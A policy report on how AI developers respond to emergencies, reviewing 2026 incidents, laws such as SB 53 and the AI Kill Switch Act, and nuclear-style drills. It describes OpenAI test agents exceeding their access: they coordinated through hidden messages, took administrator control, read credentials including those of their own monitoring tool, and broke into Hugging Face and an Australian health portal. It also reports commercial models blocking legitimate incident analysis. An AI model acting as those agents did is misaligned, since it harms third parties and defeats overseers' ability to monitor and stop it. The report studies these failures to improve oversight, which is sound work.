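Neither of Z.ai's reasons would justify withholding an emergency plan for today's models. An incident can happen with a model well short of AGI, and uncertainty is a reason to revise a published plan often. In 2025, Z.ai (Zhipu) also refused to describe its technical safety teams, saying the information was confidential. That refusal is easier to understand, since competitors can learn from a list of teams what a company is working on and whom to recruit.

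Security is a better argument, and probably the one most companies would make. A full emergency plan would tell attackers which signals trigger an alarm, so they could stay just below the threshold. It might also name the person who can shut down a model, making them an obvious target for a fake phone call. To judge whether a plan works, outsiders need to know only when the company last tested it, what kind of test it was, how long the response took and whether the company fixed the problems it found. These details would be much less useful to an attacker, though a very slow response time might encourage one. OpenAI evidently thought such details safe enough to publish for Control Room, since it gave the length of the delay and explained what causes it.

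## What have real rollbacks, suspensions and incidents at AI developers shown?

Since April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have each withdrawn a widely used model from customers. OpenAI has also dealt with agents that broke into computers belonging to the Australian government and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Records of these unplanned events give dates, and sometimes clock times, for steps that the companies' survey answers did not time. Each model withdrawal took about a day or less. Stopping agents inside OpenAI took much longer, mainly because staff who saw warning signs let the work continue. The Australian government did not hear about one break-in for four weeks, although OpenAI already knew about it.

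### Taking a product away from customers

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because a small trial group of users had liked it.

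Staff watched the feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could tell that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published its first explanation late on Tuesday. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, found that explanation rather thin but compared the longer one that followed to a good report on a service outage.

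About four days therefore passed between full release and full rollback, and the rollback itself took one of them. OpenAI later cited this rollback in its survey answers, although it took 24 hours and the question set a limit of 12. The company says it went slowly to keep the service stable, so it could perhaps go faster if it accepted some risk of crashes. The change to the system prompt may be the more useful precedent, because it reduced the harm on the day staff recognized the problem, before the rollback.

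On Friday, June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's statement, quoted by Willison (2026), says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says Anthropic announced the same day that it had disabled both models for every customer. The withdrawal therefore took at most 6 hours and 39 minutes if "the same day" means Eastern time, or 9 hours and 39 minutes if it means Pacific time, where Anthropic has its headquarters. Either would meet the survey's 12-hour standard for customers, though the announcement does not show when the last copy stopped responding.

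CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not asked for a general shutdown. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that everyone lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to apply the order to only some users. A tabletop exercise could have revealed this gap, but only if the planners had thought of such an order.

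The suspension lasted 19 days. On July 1, Anthropic restored the models in its own apps and on its own platform, and access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services was to follow. The later return on those services suggests that a developer has less direct control over models that run through its partners, which could also matter when it needs to withdraw a model quickly.

Both withdrawals were easier than a serious emergency might be. The government made Anthropic's decision for it, during a working afternoon in San Francisco, and customers could still use Anthropic's other models. OpenAI had a weekend to decide. Neither model did anything to avoid being switched off, so these successful rollbacks are little evidence of how well a developer would handle an emergency in which the system is still acting.

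### Three weekend alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI faced an emergency in July 2026. Agents taking an internal test of hacking ability got onto the internet and, between July 11 and 13, broke into Hugging Face's systems to find material that would help them pass. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's August technical report describes three alerts, all of which fell on a weekend.

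The first came on Saturday, June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Responders traced the suspicious activity to the hacking test and found that agents were using a shared internal server to leave each other messages and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. These responders would have passed a call-out drill, because they received the alert, investigated it and understood a good part of what was happening, but they made the wrong decision about what to do next.

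On Sunday, July 5, a second alert came after the agents' heavy activity knocked out the server. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a replacement running about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Agents reached the open internet early on July 8, less than 47 hours after the replacement server came online.

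Staff had repaired the server quickly but had not dealt with the behavior that caused the damage. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time that the messages between agents were significant. Another team had noticed some of those messages, and some forbidden internet access, around May 26. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the report as an account of warning signs that the company had missed or failed to act on, and the dates support that reading.

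The third alert came on July 19 at 12:03 UTC, just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 entries in a store of OpenAI's passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI does not say how much of the delay was spent reaching people, understanding the alert or deciding what to do, each of which would call for a different drill.

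In the hours after the runs were stopped, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. They also blocked anyone from restarting the hacking test. The cleanup mattered because on July 19, agents running on a different model had used material left over from the earlier intrusion to regain administrator access.

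Confirming that the research model had stopped took longer still. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down. But OpenAI says all training and use of the main model ended on July 25, and on July 29 it found and stopped one more saved version from the same family. Confirmation is the last part of the time needed to withdraw a model. Here it came ten days after the third alert, and these models ran only inside the company. A model that also ran on partners' machines might take longer to track down.

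These times come from OpenAI itself. It let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But they studied how the agents had behaved, and Redwood Research, which also published the report, gives the investigation's period as June 26 to July 13, which ends before the alert that finally led OpenAI to act.

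### What Hugging Face had to work out alone

Hugging Face found the intruders without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that the company had closed the entry point, removed the attackers, replaced stolen credentials and told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose agents the attackers were. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

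Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies compared findings and realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it made the connection and the public the next day. That was fast, but Hugging Face had already contained the attack, so it mainly learned from the notice who was responsible.

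Hugging Face's account also shows two weaknesses in its preparation. The intrusion ran over a weekend, and the company afterward improved its alerts so that serious ones would reach a responder within minutes on any day. When staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. A drill with a realistic attack log would have revealed this problem in an afternoon. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model that they could run on their own machines, and Hugging Face now advises others to choose and check such a model before an incident.

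### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

While the warning signs at OpenAI were accumulating, another of its agents got into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The agent had been researching medical spending and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI and the Australian government both missed the intrusion at the time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had not detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

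The break-in happened on June 18, or early on June 19 in Australia. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began reviewing old training and test runs, and in August the review uncovered the break-in. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to August 11. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents released to the Australian parliament in November, says OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12.

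OpenAI then waited until September 10 to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It sent the email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays the company's later explanation, says OpenAI had wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete. The company accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

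The choice of inbox is hard to explain. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's digital intelligence agency, contacted OpenAI's team in Australia six days later. Any member of that team could have telephoned on August 12. OpenAI had not mentioned any government contacts for emergencies in its survey answers. It may have had some but not thought this incident serious enough to use them.

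The agency was slow as well. Its cybersecurity staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email 35 and a half hours after it arrived. After the weekend, they confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, September 15, and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until September 19. Nuclear plants test their links to local governments every month, partly to make sure someone is ready to receive a notification.

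The portal closed 89 days after the break-in. OpenAI did not know what its agent had done for the first 55 days, then knew for 29 days before telling the agency, which took another five days to close the portal. If OpenAI had sent the same email on August 12 and the agency had taken just as long, the portal would have been offline by about August 17. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it until the portal closed.

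The damage appears to have been small. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records. But OpenAI probably could not be sure of this in mid-August, when it had just begun investigating. A nuclear plant has to notify the county long before anyone knows how an emergency will turn out.

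### How long each step took

The table gives the main intervals. Where the sources give only dates, the figures are in whole days.

| Interval | GPT-4o rollback | Fable 5 suspension | Hugging Face break-in | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start of the problem to the alert or discovery that led to action | About 2 days | Does not apply, as the government gave the order | 8 days | 55 days |
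| From that point to the first containment | Less than a day | Under 10 hours | 5 hours 34 minutes | Does not apply, as OpenAI found it in old records |
| From the start of withdrawal to its end | About 24 hours | Within the same 10 hours | 10 days, to the last known version | Does not apply |
| From the developer's knowing to its telling those affected | About 2 days | Same day | Same day | 29 days |
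| Recovery | Immediate, since the old version took over | 19 days | Case by case, with no single date | Agency closed the portal 5 days after the email |

The Hugging Face column makes OpenAI's response look faster than it was, because it starts with the break-in on July 11. The first alert came on June 27, and OpenAI stopped the tests 22 days later.

The long intervals in the table have different causes. In the Medicare case, most of the time passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed, so better monitoring would have helped most. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the victim suffered any harm, but it had no rule about when to stop. Practicing the switch from one model version to another would have made little difference in either case.

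### What the companies changed

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would invite some users to try certain updates early, announce even small updates, and treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch. These steps might prevent another bad release or help explain one sooner, but they would not make the next rollback faster, and they included no drills or outside checks.

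Anthropic's models came back with new safeguards and changes to access, according to McCann. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the previous two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. The new safeguards and access changes govern what the models do and who may use them, not how the company would handle an emergency of its own.

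OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face incident cover much more of emergency response. It has expanded the automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

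The rule about pausing is probably the most important of these, because it requires staff to have a conclusive reason to keep a test running. On June 27, after establishing that the activity was real, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. On July 19, a response within the hour that the two targets allow would have come by 13:03 UTC, an hour and 40 minutes before agents began reading the store of passwords and keys.

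The rule as described applies to the monitors of written reasoning, but the alerts of June 27 and July 19 came from a cybersecurity tool. OpenAI says it is drafting wider triggers that will also cover security signals. It will set out who may pause work, isolate systems, arrange to notify affected parties and approve a restart. In its survey answers, OpenAI had already claimed to have formal incident plans and response leads. The incident confirmed that it had people on call, but the need to clarify who decides suggests that those plans left out some of the most important details.

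OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company made this claim after studying the incident in detail and tuning its searches to the behavior it found, so detecting this incident is an easier test than detecting the next one will be. A page alone also would not have been enough, since staff had investigated an alert two weeks before the break-in and left the agents running.

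In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a mechanism for stopping research jobs. It seems to fulfill another promise in the August plan, to develop a way to halt tests quickly across the company. A faster mechanism would have changed nothing on June 27, however, because the staff decided not to stop.

The Australian documents contain a hint of a change in notification. A government staffer's email of September 18 cited news reports that OpenAI would make incidents public within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. If the 12-day limit had applied to the Medicare incident from August 12, OpenAI would have had to publish by August 28, nearly two weeks before it sent its email. But the schedule, as the staffer described it, covers publication rather than direct notification, and it lets OpenAI judge when an incident is ready.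 Governments may also prefer incidents to stay unpublished. The same day, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the Medicare incident without mutual agreement.

The August plan includes regular testing, mostly of equipment. Automated programs will try to get past the barriers around research systems and check that the alarms go off, much like a nuclear plant's surveillance tests. The plan contains no drill for the people who answer the alarms, such as sending a false alert on a Sunday morning and timing how long the on-call staff take to pause a test. The 30-minute targets would make such a drill easy to grade.

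The plan also does not provide for regular outside checks of the response. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, helped to validate OpenAI's main findings, and METR and Redwood Research studied the agents, but all three became involved after the damage was done. Under the plan, a group of OpenAI's own safety leaders and a committee of its foundation's board provide continuing oversight. According to The Decoder, METR has since argued for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, with access to the models, full transcripts, training data and staff. An outsider checking only the response would need much less, mainly the alert logs and interviews with whoever was on call.

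## Do laws and governments require AI developers to test their plans?

California, New York and the European Union require the largest AI developers to write down how they will manage severe risks and to report serious incidents, but none requires an emergency drill. China has published more detailed but non-binding advice on responding to AI emergencies. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require developers to keep a way to shut down their models, but auditors would check a shutdown only after the government had ordered it.

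### What each text asks for

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the EU, the AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter covers severe risks, or in another way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares these texts with China's rules, including emergency guidelines that the standards committee TC260 issued in September 2025.

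| Text | Must a plan exist? | Must it be public? | Must the developer exercise it? | Do outsiders check it? | Must the developer report incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, a framework that covers "responding to critical safety incidents" | Yes | No | No audit | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury" |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, a framework that must "describe in detail" how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes | No | No audit | Within 72 hours |
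| EU Code of Practice | Yes, a safety and security framework, before a model goes on the market | A summary, where needed | No | Outside evaluators test some models | Two days for "serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure", five for serious cybersecurity breaches, longer for other harms |
| China's TC260 guidelines | Advised | Not required | Preparation advised, not required | Separate rules require a security assessment of models before release | Yes, under separate rules |
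| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | No, only a "technical capability" to stop and shut down models | No | No | Only after an emergency order | Within 15 days |

The American laws require developers to publish safety frameworks, as most large developers already do. SB 53 requires a framework to cover incident response, among other subjects, but a developer could do so in a paragraph. Still, a legal duty to publish is useful. Twenty companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks, but Zhang and colleagues report that eight of them had not done so.

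SB 53 also requires developers to follow what they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million. New York can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million. If a developer's framework promises a live drill every year, skipping the drill could break the law in California. This makes existing promises more reliable, but it may discourage new ones, because a cautious lawyer might advise leaving drills out of the framework to avoid this risk.

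### Deadlines for telling the government

The reporting deadlines differ enough to complicate an emergency. Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, that its model has helped attackers knock out a regional power grid and that hospital patients are in danger. The developer would have until Tuesday morning to alert the authorities under California's 24-hour rule, until Wednesday under the EU Code, and until Thursday under New York's rule. It would have until March 16 to report to the federal government under the AI Kill Switch Act, if Congress had passed it.

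The shortest of these deadlines is 24 hours, while a nuclear plant has 15 minutes to notify the state and counties after declaring an emergency. Some extra time is reasonable, because a grid failure is harder to trace to an AI model than a coolant leak is to a reactor. A more serious gap is that the deadlines cover only reporting, so a developer could meet all of them and still leave the model running.

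These laws also don't require anyone to test the reporting channel, as nuclear plants must do every month. A developer might first contact California's Office of Emergency Services to report a real incident. When OpenAI reported the Medicare break-in to the Australian government, the email sat in an inbox for more than 35 hours.

Some incidents would not have to be reported, because California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into a government website and hurt nobody, the incident might fall outside the definition, even though it would be useful evidence of how well the developer detects and stops its own agents.

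### Audits in Illinois, guidelines in China

Illinois has gone further on outside checks with its frontier AI law, SB 315, which requires independent audits from 2028. How much these audits reveal about emergency response will depend on what the auditors examine. If they only compare a developer's conduct with its framework, they can ask for records of any drills it promised, but they can't criticize it for failing to run drills it never promised. They would learn more by testing the response directly, for example by calling the duty officer at 3 a.m.

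Zhang and colleagues note that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The TC260 guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They also set out how companies should prepare for an emergency, watch for early signs, contain the harm, and assess their response afterward. The guidelines are closer to an emergency plan than anything in the American laws, but companies are not required to follow them.

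China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power and telecommunications networks, to rehearse their emergency plans periodically. Training a frontier model does not in itself make a company such an operator.

Zhang and colleagues are more interested in prevention than response. They compare their proposals to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and most of the laws they describe also prioritize prevention. Preventing a disaster is better than responding to one, but fire drills are still necessary in buildings that meet fire codes. The researchers do recommend regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents and near misses, so that staff at developers, computing providers and government agencies remember the procedures.

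### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026. It would apply to a company that offers an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The computing power used to develop the system must also be worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions every year.

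Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, DHS would have to issue rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to stop inference (the process by which a model produces output), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The sponsors' summary, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), also lists throttling among the required abilities, but in the bill itself, throttling and rollback are options that DHS must consider when it writes the rules. DHS would also publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, but these might not appear until three months after the rules.

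The bill contains no requirement to try any of this beforehand. DHS might argue that a company "maintains" a capability only if it tests it regularly, and it could write that into the rules, which it must revisit every year. But the bill does not tell it to. The emergency procedure would work as follows:

1. DHS determines that a covered incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.
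2. It orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident, up to a complete shutdown.
3. The company preserves the model's weights and operating records, warns users as far as practicable and confirms that it has carried out the order.
4. DHS verifies this through an audit, remote data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, and sends Congress a report on the incident and the order.
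5. The company may ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force. DHS has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

The first outside test of a company's shutdown mechanism would therefore be an actual emergency. DHS might discover only then that the mechanism doesn't shut down copies running at a cloud partner. The bill also sets no time limit for the shutdown, so a company that rehearsed would have no legal standard for how quickly it must finish. DHS could set a deadline in a particular order, but that would come too late for the company to rehearse meeting it.

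### Faults, fines and the Hugging Face problem

A company that broke the rules could face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order, after notice and a chance for a hearing. But a "technical defect" would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. This lets a company repair a fault it finds in its own test without being punished, but it also protects a company that never looks for faults. If a shutdown mechanism failed on the day of an order, the company could argue that it had just discovered the defect and had 30 days to fix it. DHS would surely object, but the text makes no exception for emergency orders. The NRC's new equipment indicator has a similar weakness, because it counts an outage only from the time of discovery.

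The maximum fine is severe for some companies and modest for others. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so each day of defiance could cost it more than 14 days' revenue. For a company that earns $50 billion a year from its system, the daily fine would be a much smaller share of a day's revenue:

$20 million ÷ ($50 billion ÷ 365) ≈ 15%

If the order stopped most of that company's business, obeying could cost more than the fine. The company still seems unlikely to defy the order openly, because the government could also go to court and customers would notice. But it might be tempted to spend a few days arguing about what the order required.

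The bill defines four kinds of covered incident: interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown system, and loss of control. Loss of control means that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this definition could include an office assistant that takes on a harmless extra task, so companies might have to report many trivial events or decide for themselves which ones matter.

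The definition may also miss the event that supporters cite most, the Hugging Face break-in, because it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the break-in began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems that incident caused. A court might decide that agents have left the test once they break into another company's computers, but it would be safer for Congress to state this in the bill.

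Lieu's office also cites the June suspension of two Anthropic models. Under the bill, however, DHS could issue an order only after a covered incident had occurred. If the government was worried in June about what the models could do, rather than something they had done, the bill would not have given it the power it needed.

### Supporters and critics

The best argument for the bill is that no American law guarantees that a developer can stop its own model. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, makes this argument in the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Developers say they can, but a legal duty would apply to every large company and remain in force after a change of management. It would also replace improvised measures, such as the government's use of an export law against Anthropic in June, with a known procedure. Companies would have to be able to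 suspend particular accounts or users, so an order like the one in June might not cut off every customer.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, compares the mechanism to the brakes that allow a car to go fast. He expects developers with reliable controls to win customers in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. He may be right, but his comparison also supports requiring tests of the mechanism, since many countries require regular brake tests. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll shows that the idea is popular, but it doesn't show whether this bill would guarantee that capability.

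The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI did. These dates don't support the suggestion in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, that the bill may be a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, raises a stronger objection in the article. He warns of "a false baseline of safety", in which companies do only the legal minimum. This criticism is especially persuasive here because the minimum doesn't include testing the off switch. A company could truthfully tell its customers that it complied with the law without knowing whether the switch worked. Requiring a test would answer much of this objection, but not Thierer's broader worry that the government would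 misuse its power to take models offline. DHS could keep a model offline for up to a week before it had to answer an appeal, and a future administration might use that power against a company it disliked.

Thierer also doubts that the government could act quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He is probably right about attacks that last minutes. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were active for days, and an order can still limit the damage if the developer is slow or unwilling to act. An order would do little about stolen or openly published weights. When DHS updates the definitions, the bill requires it to consider how companies release weights, but the bill includes no way to recall them.

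### Where the federal proposals stand

As of November 26, 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Broadband Breakfast reported no amendments. Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends on January 3. Without one, he would have to reintroduce the bill. He would then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats will control the House next year and have elected him to their fourth-highest post. President Trump may still refuse to sign it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects pressure for frontier safety laws but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

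A rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would go further on outside checks. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), it would require developers of frontier models to write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organizations. The Commerce Department would license these organizations, which would assess how developers respond to the risks they detect, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend development when a company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The government could therefore step in before an incident, which the AI Kill Switch Act would not allow.

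The FRONTIER Act could also weaken the state laws. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If it passed unchanged, the Illinois audits might never begin. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, circulated a summary on November 19 of a version that would keep stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast found that no bill text had followed. Zhang and colleagues note that generally only Congress can override these laws, and a president cannot do so by executive order.

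A third bill, the American AI Security Act, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take 30 more, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The reviews would look for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but would not test whether the developer could withdraw a model in an emergency.

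For now, federal policy relies on cooperation. An executive order of June 2 invites developers to give the government early access to their models but rules out mandatory licensing. In September, the heads of six large technology companies signed an accord with Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and reports that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

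### Exercises run by governments

Governments can also hold voluntary exercises with companies. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran a four-hour tabletop exercise with more than 50 participants from government and industry. They discussed how they would share information and work together after an attack on an AI system. CISA held a second tabletop that September, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for voluntary information sharing between companies and agencies. CISA is part of DHS and would write the rules under the AI Kill Switch Act, so this experience could be useful. However, tabletops are discussions, so they could not test how quickly a company would stop a model.

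Governments sometimes use the word "exercise" for tests that do not involve practicing an emergency response. For example, in July 2025 an international network of AI safety institutes published the results of a "joint testing exercise" on how AI agents behave and how to measure that behavior.

The broadest recent count is in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge. Its researchers looked for public evidence of preparedness in 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, India and Brazil. Among other things, they checked whether each country had held an emergency exercise with an AI scenario since the start of 2024, and whether it had taken part in a multinational one. Their evidence runs to August 31, 2026.

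At least seven of the 24 countries had taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario. The report publishes grades but not the answers behind them, so this count is inferred from the grading rules. Seven countries received one of the top two grades for sharing information about AI risks across borders and exercising together, and both grades require taking part in such an exercise. The true number may be higher, because a country that joined an exercise but had no information-sharing agreement or joint safety guidance would receive a lower grade.

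National exercises are harder to count. About 40% of the countries received one of the top two grades for incident response, both of which require an emergency plan that covers AI. However, a country can meet the practical requirement by having dealt with a real incident instead of holding an exercise, so the 40% may include countries that have not rehearsed their plans.

Even the firmer figure of seven is weak evidence about AI developers. The researchers drew on reports from regional bodies such as APCERT, a network of national computer emergency teams in the Asia-Pacific region. A drill in which these teams respond to malware written with AI could count as an AI scenario, even if no developer took part and nobody tried to stop a model. The World Internet Conference warns that a lack of public evidence doesn't prove that a country has done nothing, and a government might well keep an exercise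 about a national emergency secret.

Countries received even lower grades for the powers they would rehearse in such an exercise. Only five received one of the top two grades for controls on deployment. Those grades require both an arrangement for suspending, withdrawing or rolling back AI systems and a case since 2024 in which the authorities suspended, withdrew or restricted one. The report points to public health as a model for joint exercises. In April 2026, the World Health Organization ran a multinational simulation, Polaris II, to test how information flowed between countries and how quickly they could mobilize staff.

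## Which nuclear testing practices would work for AI developers?

Nuclear plants' time limits for raising the alarm and routine tests of standby equipment would suit AI developers with little change. Exercises at fixed intervals, outside graders and published results could also work, but developers would have to tie the exercises to model releases and keep some details private. None of these practices would let a developer withdraw a model whose weights are already public, because the developer cannot switch off other people's copies.

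### What researchers have proposed

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, covers what a developer can do once customers are using a model. The developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove functions, forbid some uses, or shut the model down. The framework divides the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. During preparation, the developer sets thresholds for action, decides who has authority, agrees on fallbacks with customers whose services protect lives, and trains its operators for likely or severe events, including behavior nobody has seen before.

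One of the framework's hypothetical cases begins at 1 a.m., when a model starts giving irrelevant answers to about 15% of requests. A user has asked one copy of the model to develop a universal antiviral drug, and that copy is hijacking requests to other copies to gain computing power. An automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential users, and by 5 a.m. the night team has worked out that something has tampered with the requests. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the playbook and shuts the model down without waking them.

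The case settles who may act at night, but its numbers need checking. The automatic limit trips when users mark 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. People see only about a tenth of the faulty responses, because software handles the rest. If the limit is a share of all responses, complaints about the fault can reach only half of it at first:

0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5%

Over the next hour, the faulty share rises to 30%, and complaints would reach 3% only if every affected user complained. If the limit is a share of the responses that people see, the alarm would trip much sooner. An engineer could find out how the limit is defined by feeding simulated complaints into the alarm.

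Zhang and colleagues arrange similar measures under the four phases of China's emergency response law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In the response phase, a developer would suspend public and internal access to a dangerous model and could call in outside experts it had vetted in advance. Companies that rent out computing power could cut off a model that was copying itself. The researchers acknowledge that safety frameworks mainly serve the first two phases. They recommend tabletop exercises in the last phase, but a developer also needs to practice before its first emergency, as a new nuclear plant must before it gets a full-power license.

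In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report for the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues examine loss of control, in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers define how staff escalate a warning, hold regular training exercises to make sure escalation works, and prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. They also warn that containment may fail if the system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. In that case, detecting the problem early would help much more than being able to shut the system down quickly.

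The proposal closest to nuclear practice comes from *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society. The agenda calls for tabletop and operational exercises on events such as the theft of a model or tampering with its training. These would show who has the authority to act and where existing playbooks fall short. Developers, the businesses that use their models, and regulators would each have their own playbook, and exercises would validate the playbooks before most organizations adopted them. The agenda also proposes tools for isolating a model or rolling it back to a version known to be safe. The experts ranked this work third for cost-effectiveness, but it did not make their top ten for importance.

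### Exercises that keep up with the models

Nuclear plants hold a graded exercise every two years. A developer could hold one every three months and another before each major release. A fixed schedule would show whether the company keeps practicing when it is busy, since managers preparing a launch will always have a reason to postpone an exercise.

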